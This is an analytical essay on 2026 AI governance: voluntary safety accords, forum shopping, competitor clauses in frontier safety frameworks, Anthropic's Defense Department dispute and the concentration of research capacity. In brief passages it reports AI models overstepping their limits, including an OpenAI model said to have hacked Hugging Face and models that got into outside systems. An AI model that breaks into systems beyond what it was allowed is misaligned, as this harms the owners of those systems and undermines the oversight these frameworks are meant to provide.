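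The complaint is significant because the Partnership's evenly split board was meant to prevent it. But Access Now was complaining about products, and the board's votes don't affect what Amazon or Microsoft does with its own products. Access Now had less to lose by leaving than a company would, since it had no customers to reassure, and it had better places to take its demand. In June 2021 Access Now, Amnesty International and other groups published an open letter, signed by more than 170 organisations, calling for a worldwide ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces. By then Access Now was also pressing the EU to include such a ban in the AI Act.

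Some people left the Partnership because it achieved too little, while Meta objected that the EU code demanded too much. A voluntary body that tries to satisfy companies such as Meta is likely to lose groups such as Access Now. Losing those groups would do little damage to its budget, so it has a reason to worry more about the companies.

### The White House accord

The White House accord is a case in which a company could write the text itself. On 24 September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the accord grew out of their conversation. They talked about concerns over AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026).

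Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who gathered support, and sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with President Trump on 29 September. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, though two of them said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. The process took five days and produced a text of about 300 words.

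Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump also signed. The text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, calls for four layers of control at each company but set no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some dates when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

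| Layer | What each company promised | Dates set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry; stop them from hacking into systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
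| External auditor or evaluator | Let an independent outsider assess the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an assessment |
| Committee of independent directors | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they find | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

A company could meet all of these dates without an outsider having assessed any model. The auditor also checks only whether a company's controls work as the company intends, so a company with modest aims could pass easily. The text sets no limit that a model must stay below and does not require a company to delay a release if the auditor finds a fault.

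The signatories held very different views, but AP noted that they were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before, which helps to explain why they signed. Amodei wanted compulsory testing, which the accord did not require. He told reporters that "how we address those risks is still under discussion". But Anthropic could sign and still ask for a law, and the signatories had agreed to meet regularly to write further standards. If it had refused to sign, Anthropic would have left that work to companies that wanted weaker standards. OpenAI had just halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which was more than the accord required.

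Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed, and no reason is on record for either. Huang had tried to win Nadella's support, according to 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a Vietnamese summary of American reporting, so Microsoft had not been overlooked. Bezos founded Amazon but no longer runs it, which may mean that he could not commit the company over lunch. That would explain Amazon not signing that day better than it would explain the following two months. The administration's statement about the December meeting named only the original six.

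It is tempting to say that Microsoft and Amazon were free riding on the accord. But a company free-rides to avoid a cost, and this text would have cost them little. Both had signed the EU code, which asks for more, and Nadella had endorsed Demis Hassabis's plan for outside tests. Perhaps they disliked a document that a competitor had circulated a few days earlier. Perhaps they saw no benefit in it. (Other guests, including the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir, did not sign either, according to Hindustan Times, but neither company is a leading developer of frontier models.)

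### Nvidia's alliance for open models

Huang had already helped to start another initiative, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced in July 2026, days after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The alliance's members develop and share tools for AI safety and cyber defence. Hugging Face joined, as did Mistral, Microsoft, Adobe, Dell and the automation company UiPath. The alliance's website lists more than 100 companies, according to Tech.eu, but Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not among them.

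Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, was open about one of the company's motives. He said Nvidia was "trying to get in front of this conversation" in Washington about regulating open and closed models. Nvidia has a commercial reason to do so, because users who download open models often run them on its chips, while Google and Amazon can run models on chips they design themselves. A rule that made open models harder to release would remove some of Nvidia's customers.

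Weatherford also explained OpenAI's absence by saying that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software that now runs the alliance, was vetting a queue of hundreds of companies. He didn't say that OpenAI was in the queue. The alliance grew out of an open letter in which more than 200 companies, including OpenAI and Google, asked the White House to support open-source AI. The two companies may be waiting for approval, or they may have found it easier to sign a letter than to join an organisation whose members share security tools with rivals.

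Anthropic's absence is less surprising, since it sells access to closed models. Meta's is the hardest to explain by commercial interest, because an alliance that defends open models should suit it. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta announced it was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would soon open those of a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2. Meta may have seen no need to join an alliance founded by Nvidia because it already had its own organisation for this purpose, the AI Alliance, which it started with IBM in 2023. Meta has not explained its absence, and because the Nvidia-founded group has a long queue of applicants, a company's absence is weak evidence that it refused to join.

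### Choosing a friendly forum

With so many initiatives on offer, a company that wants approval for its preferred rules can take them to the organisation most likely to agree. This is forum shopping, a term that lawyers use for choosing a favourable court. (Companies could find another text to sign in Paris, where supporters launched a call on AI on 9 November 2026.)

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes how a sponsor chooses a body to certify its idea, such as a technical standard. In the model, the sponsor needs other people to adopt the idea, but they can't judge its quality themselves, so they rely on the certifying body. Some bodies care mainly about the adopters and approve only good ideas. Others give more weight to the sponsor and are easier to satisfy. The sponsor wants the most lenient body whose approval adopters will still believe.

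Suppose an idea's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and adopters will accept it only if they expect a quality of at least 7. A body that cared only about adopters would approve ideas above 7, so the sponsor would have a 30% chance of success. A more lenient body might approve everything above 4. The ideas it approved would have an average quality of 7, just enough for adopters to accept them, and the sponsor's chance of success would rise to 60%. If a body approved everything above 3, the average would fall to 6.5 and adopters would reject the ideas it approved.

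If people are more suspicious and need to expect a quality of 9, the sponsor must use a body that approves only ideas above 8, which leaves it a 20% chance of success. A sponsor with a less attractive idea therefore has to choose a stricter judge. It can also make concessions, such as charging less for the technology, so that people will adopt it on weaker evidence. In a later study with Benjamin Chiao, Lerner and Tirole compared the rules of real standard-setting organisations and found that those friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them.

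Zuckerberg had several forums to compare in the summer of 2026. White House officials were considering the regulator modelled on FINRA and presented the idea to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-August. David Sacks preferred something like the American film industry's voluntary ratings. *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构*, by 张, describes both options and reports Sacks's argument that film ratings had worked because they headed off more intrusive government action. Sacks compared the proposed regulator to a motor-vehicle office where AI models would queue for inspection.

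In a phone call during the week of 17 August, Zuckerberg told Trump that he opposed the FINRA idea, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*, which relays a report by Politico. Another person briefed on the call said that Zuckerberg hadn't asked Trump to drop the plan but had urged that anyone appointed to the new body share the president's light-touch approach. If both accounts are right, Zuckerberg was trying to avoid strict oversight and, in case the body was created anyway, to influence who was appointed to it.

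Five weeks later he brought his own text to the same president. As Lerner and Tirole's model would predict, he chose a forum that was likely to approve it. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Whether the forum was credible enough depends on whom Meta needed to persuade. The accord did little to reassure sceptical academics such as Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing", AP reported. But if the accord was mainly meant to convince the administration and Congress that they needn't create a regulator, Trump's signature was about the best approval available.

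In the model's terms, the external auditor is a concession. It makes the promise easier to believe, but only slightly as long as each company chooses its own auditor and doesn't have to publish the results.

In the model, a sponsor that avoids a strict body escapes its judgment altogether. Meta could do that in Washington, where every proposal was voluntary or unfinished, but the comparison doesn't hold in Brussels, because the AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code. Forum shopping is therefore most useful to companies before a legislature has acted, and in 2026 they had many options in the United States.

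### Which reasons the cases support

Companies rarely have a single reason for staying out, and the reasons differ in how well the cases support them.

| Reason | Cases that support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure | Meta and the EU code; xAI and its copyright chapter | Rivals subject to the same law signed |
| Business model | Nvidia's alliance for open models | Mistral releases open weights but signed the EU code; Meta does too but isn't listed in Nvidia's alliance |
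| Secrecy | xAI and the EU's transparency chapter; possibly xAI and the Frontier Model Forum | Google worried about trade secrets and still signed |
| Distrust of the convener or other members | Access Now and the Partnership on AI; possibly Baidu, and xAI and the Forum | Neither company has said so |
| Free riding | Possibly Microsoft and Amazon, with the White House accord | The accord would have cost them little |
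| Wanting to draft | Zuckerberg's accord; Nvidia's effort to shape the debate on open models | Others also shaped the accord; companies sign texts they didn't write |

Of the possible explanations, free riding has the weakest support, even though it is the standard economic account of why people don't contribute to a common good. This is partly because nobody admits to it, but also because most of these initiatives require so little that a company gains hardly anything by staying out. Companies that refused more often worried about how others could use their signature, for example to enforce a vague promise or demand information about their training data. If joint norms became more demanding, free riding would probably become more common.

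Legal exposure and secrecy are better supported as reasons for refusing, because Meta and xAI took costly steps consistent with their stated concerns. Meta kept products out of Europe, and xAI went to court. But such concerns don't always lead a company to refuse. Google had similar objections and chose to join and argue from inside.

### Meta's refusal and Meta's draft

Meta refused the EU code in July 2025 and wrote most of the White House accord fourteen months later. Zuckerberg's actions in the months before the accord count against the explanation that Meta had changed its mind about safety rules. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he helped persuade Trump not to sign the order in May 2026. In August he opposed the regulator modelled on FINRA. Meta could still have changed its mind, because AI had become much more capable since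 it refused the code, and Meta was one of the companies that had disclosed incidents in which models got into outside systems.

A better explanation is that Meta accepts safety procedures as long as it keeps the final decision. Under the EU code, the Commission interprets the promises and can use its powers under the Act. Under the FINRA plan, a new body would have examined models before release. The accord leaves both the controls and the decision to release a model with each company. Meta had also signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, which let each company set its own thresholds for danger.

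The accord resembles what Meta already planned to do. In August, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them. Seven weeks later, oversight by independent directors became the accord's fourth layer. Meta would have had to change much less than a company without such oversight.

Zuckerberg defended this position on principle in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, his August essay, arguing that the main danger is one government, company or AI system holding too much power. He wrote that someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer would win cases they deserved to lose, whereas courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. In cybersecurity, he likewise expects that giving everyone powerful tools would help defenders repair their systems. He therefore sees restrictions on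 access as a step towards centralisation. He also argued that any policy that delayed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead.

The argument is stronger for software than for biology. A company can fix a program soon after someone finds a flaw, but a new vaccine takes months at best. Zuckerberg acknowledged that there are few precedents for judging the biological risk. Wide access is also compatible with testing, since under Hassabis's plan everyone could use a model once it had passed. Meta's main difficulty is that an open-weight release can't be reversed, so a careful evaluator would want more time with an open model than with a closed one. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* notes that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

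Principle and commercial interest both predict nearly everything Meta did. Their predictions differ on the accord itself, because someone worried mainly about concentrated power should be uneasy about a few chief executives agreeing on safety rules over lunch. Zuckerberg could reply that the accord keeps power divided by leaving each company free to set its own pace, but that divides it only among six very large companies, rather than among everyone.

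Meta may not simply want to keep the government out. Zuckerberg's essay suggested that developers give the government unfinished versions of their models during training, so that officials could use and review them earlier than a 30-day review before release would allow. But he presented this as a way to avoid slowing releases, and his proposal gave the government no power to stop a release. The accord did not include the idea.

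The accord acknowledges that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Meta's response to an actual bill would be the best test of its motives. Supporting a law that required every developer to hire an auditor of its own choosing would be consistent with Meta's current position. If Meta supported a law that let the government choose the auditor and block the release of a model that failed the audit, the explanation offered here would be wrong.

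## How one company's practice spreads to its rivals, and how rivalry weakens it

Meta influenced its rivals in 2026 by giving them a text to sign, whereas in 2023 Anthropic published a policy about its own models that OpenAI and Google DeepMind then imitated. Imitation can be quick because the companies don't have to negotiate. But a company that has promised its rivals nothing can also withdraw or weaken its policy, and by mid-2026 four leading developers had weakened theirs.

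### From one policy to twelve

The idea of a safety framework came from outside the companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced it in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. It consisted largely of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into levels and left the highest ones mostly undefined because it didn't yet know what models at those levels would need.

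OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for its own policy, writing that both rivals adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. This slightly overstates the speed of adoption and the policy's influence. Google DeepMind published its framework eight months after Anthropic, and the British government had meanwhile asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Anthropic probably helped most by showing that a company could publish such a policy and still release competitive models.

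In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies jointly promised to publish safety policies for frontier AI. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed ones, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The others had until the Paris summit of February 2025. Four more companies signed later. METR's December 2025 edition lists twelve companies with published policies, including the three early adopters, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

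Of the remaining eight signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework, among them Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. So the promise worked best on companies that competed directly with the early adopters, in the same country and for the same customers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei describes how competition for recruits might spread a responsible practice. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press have a similar effect, but less often.

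Amodei gives no figures, and he has an interest in believing this, since it justifies building powerful models to influence others. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the recruiting tactic but points out that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. He also objects that a company trying to lead on safety by leading on capability speeds up everyone, which isn't worth it if its own safety practices are inadequate.

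A recent case is consistent with Amodei's account but doesn't prove it. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI then both signed the White House accord, which required them to hire an external auditor or evaluator. On 16 November OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR and three other research organisations. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, the accord or its own security incidents that summer.

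### What rivals copied and what they left out

The frameworks in METR's latest comparison share a basic structure in which a developer tests its models for severe risks, then responds with security against theft, safeguards on use, and some way of holding itself to account. The three earliest frameworks had more in common. All three provided for tests during training, before release and after release, and for drawing out a model's full abilities, since a less thorough test could miss a dangerous ability. All three companies also expected to revise their policies as they learned more.

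Rivals were slower to copy the parts that give someone the power to say no. Anthropic has a named officer who must approve relevant training and release decisions, and about once a year it commissions an outsider to check whether it followed its own procedures. The seven experts who graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found weaker arrangements elsewhere. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear who could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and xAI's framework identified no decision-maker at all. (The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.)

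Precise thresholds didn't spread either, partly because there were few to copy. The reviewers complained that companies rarely quantified the level of danger that would trigger stronger safeguards, and they told even Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds.

This pattern makes sense if companies copy practices that don't put them at much of a disadvantage. A developer that sells to businesses would test its models for hacking ability anyway, so publishing the procedure adds little work. Giving an officer the power to delay a release might make it lose the lead. Screening for questions about biological weapons is at least one exception. Anthropic says that some rivals have built programs similar to the ones it uses to block these questions. The programs use computing power and sometimes annoy legitimate users, but a developer without them would face serious consequences if an attacker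 used its model.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that keeps expensive safeguards while its rivals don't may lose customers without making the world much safer. Competitor clauses address this by making a company's promise depend on what other companies do. These clauses differ in what triggers them and in whether they loosen or tighten the company's obligations.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but OpenAI's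 *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version.

The clauses in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mostly work in the opposite direction. Anthropic starts with weaker promises and accepts stricter ones if it is far ahead or its rivals are careful. The clauses apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

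| Framework | What rivals do | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May relax its own requirements, but must stay "more protective" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None will soon have a highly capable model | Must delay "as needed" until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
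| Anthropic, July 2026 | All those with such models can make a strong safety case | Must match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | One uses a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Must make "a significant effort" to match it, but need not delay |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | May decide not to adopt them either |
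| Meta, 2025 | Another model already gives attackers the same help | May place its own model in a lower risk category |

Meta's framework had no explicit clause like OpenAI's, but it reserved its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model can hardly do that if a competitor's model already enables the same attack. Both companies have since updated their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier promises to pause, and that Meta had retreated on its own. One reviewer thought all the developers now excused themselves from applying their frameworks strictly when competitors didn't follow similar practices.

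Each of these clauses requires a company to judge what its rivals are doing, often without seeing their internal safeguards. Suppose companies A and B both have a clause like OpenAI's, and both start with safeguards at 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. If either company thinks the other's safeguards are weaker, it lowers its own to 1 point above the level it believes the other has. A always underestimates B's safeguards by 3 points, while B judges A's correctly.

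| Round | A believes B is at | A moves to | B moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Both companies' safeguards weaken by a point each round after the first, even though both always follow their own rules and B never makes a mistake. A's error also becomes harder to correct, because by the time anyone checks, B really has lowered its safeguards.

A larger safety margin would stop this slide. If each company stayed 2 points above the other's apparent level, A would drop to 9 and B would have no room to go lower. The slide continues only if A's error is more than twice the margin. OpenAI's promise to announce any change would also help, because B could object before lowering its safeguards in response. But B would need to show A evidence, and it has an obvious interest in exaggerating its safeguards. An evaluator that had worked inside both companies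 would be more credible. METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, though its confidentiality obligations may limit what it can tell either about the other.

Under Anthropic's clauses, if two companies had strong safeguards but lacked "strong evidence" of each other's, neither would have to delay. They would miss a chance to be more careful but would not necessarily become less so. One careless company with a highly capable model would be enough to free every other company from having to match its careful rivals. The promise to delay when far ahead is also limited, because each month of delay reduces the lead that justifies it.

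### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, although the company had always reserved the right to reconsider if they were less careful. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do.

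The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it commits to itself is largest for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that every developer of such a model have security that makes theft unlikely, even by well-resourced attackers. Each developer should also make a strong argument that even malicious insiders couldn't get much help in causing a catastrophe, with safeguards that restrict the chief executive too. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, record and analyse all its critical development work, improve its tests and publish the results. Those commitments are substantial, but a company could fulfil them without reaching the recommended level of safety.

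Anthropic gave several reasons. It had expected clear thresholds to persuade companies and governments to act together, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules.

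Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the upper levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

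Anthropic's general argument was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is more convincing about security than about pausing, because any company can stop training a model but no private company can be sure of keeping out a determined state. Its case for not promising to stop is that stopping might do no good, and it admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

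In return, Anthropic accepted new disclosure duties. It publishes a safety roadmap with goals it calls non-binding, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October, ahead of a January 2027 deadline, it had met a roadmap goal to find weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards as effectively as the participants in its public reward programme. However, Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

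The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing. One reviewer judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The damage to the example Anthropic had set is real, but the dates don't support blaming it for its rivals' clauses, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs by 2025. Anthropic was catching up with them. The same panel still gave its framework a B-minus, the best mark of the nine companies. (Laws in California, New York and the EU now require large developers to have some kind of framework, so none of them can easily abandon the practice altogether.)

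Events later in 2026 complicate the criticism. OpenAI paused training in September without an agreement that its rivals would do the same, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that its stricter requirements slow its releases. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no clause in its policy obviously required it to. Companies can therefore still be cautious alone after weakening their promises, but they choose how cautious to be. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait.

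### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic did hold to one norm on its own in 2026, at some loss to itself. It had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department and was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. When the department demanded permission for "all lawful use" of its Claude models, Anthropic kept refusing to allow mass surveillance of Americans at home or fully autonomous weapons.

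On 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Defense Department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

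OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks within hours of the February announcement. The contract allowed all lawful uses. Sam Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits and that the agreement reflected them, but the agreement did so largely by referring to existing law and policy. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. xAI had already accepted the department's "all lawful use" standard.

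Anthropic's concerns spread to OpenAI in a weaker form. OpenAI could write the same two subjects into its contract because it didn't insist on the same power to refuse. A limit that depends on the law may change if the law changes, whereas a supplier's own limit stays until the supplier gives it up.

Anthropic has won one court challenge to its designation as a supply chain risk and lost another. In August a federal court in California set aside a designation made under a statute that defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a different statute, which covers the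 risk that any person might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation.

This reasoning could affect every developer, because all of them train their models to refuse something. Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider, arguing that no company could keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The September ruling still stood on 18 November, when the government filed its response opposing a rehearing by the full court. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant a rehearing, since it had reversed similar rulings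 in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic was large enough to withstand losing a $200 million contract, so it could keep to the norm alone. But this did much less for the people the norm was meant to protect than a joint refusal would have, because the department could buy models from Anthropic's competitors. If they had all refused too, the department would have had to accept the limits or use a less capable model. The case is also unusual because the customer was a government that could punish its supplier, so it is better evidence about political pressure than about ordinary competition.

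A company cannot always tell whether a customer respects its limits. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, reporters asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the use didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

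### Why a technical protocol holds

Anthropic has had far less trouble getting rivals to adopt its technical rules. In November 2024 it released the Model Context Protocol, a common format that lets AI models use outside tools such as calendars, databases and search engines. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google DeepMind announced support the following month. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block as a new body within the Linux Foundation.

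Without a shared protocol, developers may need a separate connector for every pairing of an AI assistant with a tool, so ten assistants and 200 tools could require 2,000 connectors. If they all support the same protocol, developers need only 210 pieces of software, one for each assistant and tool. A company that dropped the protocol would lose easy access to all the tools built for it, which gives companies a reason to keep using it even without the threat of a fine.

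Suppose a company loses 3 by adopting a protocol and gains 1 for every other company that uses it. If five rivals already use it, the company gains 5 − 3 = 2 by adopting it, but if only two do, it would lose 1 and should wait. A protocol can therefore fail to catch on, but once enough companies use it, each has its own reason to keep using it. In the earlier joining game, by contrast, a company with no private gain did better by staying out however many others joined, and the same is true for a company considering a burdensome safeguard.

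Anthropic gave the protocol to a neutral foundation, which made it safer for rivals to depend on. OpenAI and Google would be reluctant to build products on a format that Anthropic could change to suit itself. Anthropic gave up some control, but the move also made the tools its own models use more valuable.

The protocol's specification requires messages to follow an exact format. It also recommends a safety norm, that a human always be able to refuse when a model tries to use a tool. A developer that gets the format wrong finds out quickly because the connection fails, but a product that leaves out the human still works, perhaps faster, and customers may prefer it. Safety frameworks have spread in much the same way. Rivals readily adopted a shared structure and vocabulary, which make their tests easier to compare, but were much less willing to accept the provisions that could stop a release.

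## What follows when a few companies hold most of the research capacity

A provision that can stop a model's release is useful only if somebody can measure how dangerous the model is, and developers have most of the staff and equipment needed to do that. Research capacity means the computing power, skilled staff, data and model access needed to study the most capable systems. A company with this capacity influences norms even when it doesn't help draft them, because drafters have to work with existing tests and findings.

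### How concentrated the capacity is

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, *Science*, 2023) is the usual starting point. It traces how companies overtook universities.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
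| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading benchmark results from industry, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Companies' share of AI papers grew much less than their share of AI models. University researchers could still publish, but few could afford to build the systems they wrote about. US civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion.

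Continuing the trend, industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations University's summary of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. "Notable" is a judgment about technical advance, citations and historical importance, and it tends to favour expensive systems. "Industry" includes every company from Google to a start-up, so the figure doesn't by itself show that a few firms dominate. Publications are still spread more widely. China publishes the most papers, and the number of Chinese papers among the 100 most cited rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

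Stanford's 2024 AI Index reported that 70.7% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2022 and 20% into academia. In 2011, the two shares were about equal.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, about three quarters of it in chips Google designed itself. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

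Owning chips is different from doing research with them. Epoch AI points out that Google divides its computing power among Google DeepMind, its other products and cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use. The frontier laboratories probably don't use most of the world's AI computing power yet, though their share may grow considerably within a few years. The companies publish little about how they use computing power, so Epoch AI launched a separate set of estimates in September. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes these estimates of how much five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers.

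AI models now do part of the research, so a university with plenty of chips would still lack access to the newest models. Anthropic calculated that since August 2026 Claude has led 26% of its AI research and development work and taken some part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Anthropic's staff can use models that the company has not released. If those models speed up research, the company with the best one gets further ahead of everyone who has to wait for the public version.

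Outsiders also know less about how companies build these systems. UNU notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as parameter counts, dataset sizes and training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University. Part of that fall may have occurred because the index added questions and companies between the two editions.

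Companies can use this capacity to influence standards in four ways. They choose which problems to study, build the tests, decide which outsiders may examine their models, and train many of the experts whom governments later hire. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

### Choosing what to study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and Rosenblat, 2025) looks for neglected subjects. It identifies 1,178 papers about safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, then compares the output of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with that of six American universities.

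The companies increasingly concentrated on work before a model's release, mainly alignment (making a model behave as intended) and testing. They focused less on problems that appear in use, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, addictive features, hallucinations and copyright.

The companies' joint norms have the same gaps. The safety frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and barely cover whether a chatbot is addictive. The study counts publications and doesn't observe how companies decide what to study, so it can't establish whether they avoid research that could embarrass them or help someone sue them. Developers may specialise in testing before release because nobody else has the unreleased models. They may also consider a biological attack more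 serious than a badly summarised medical record, as many independent researchers do. A company that studied addiction without publishing the results would look the same in this data as one that ignored it.

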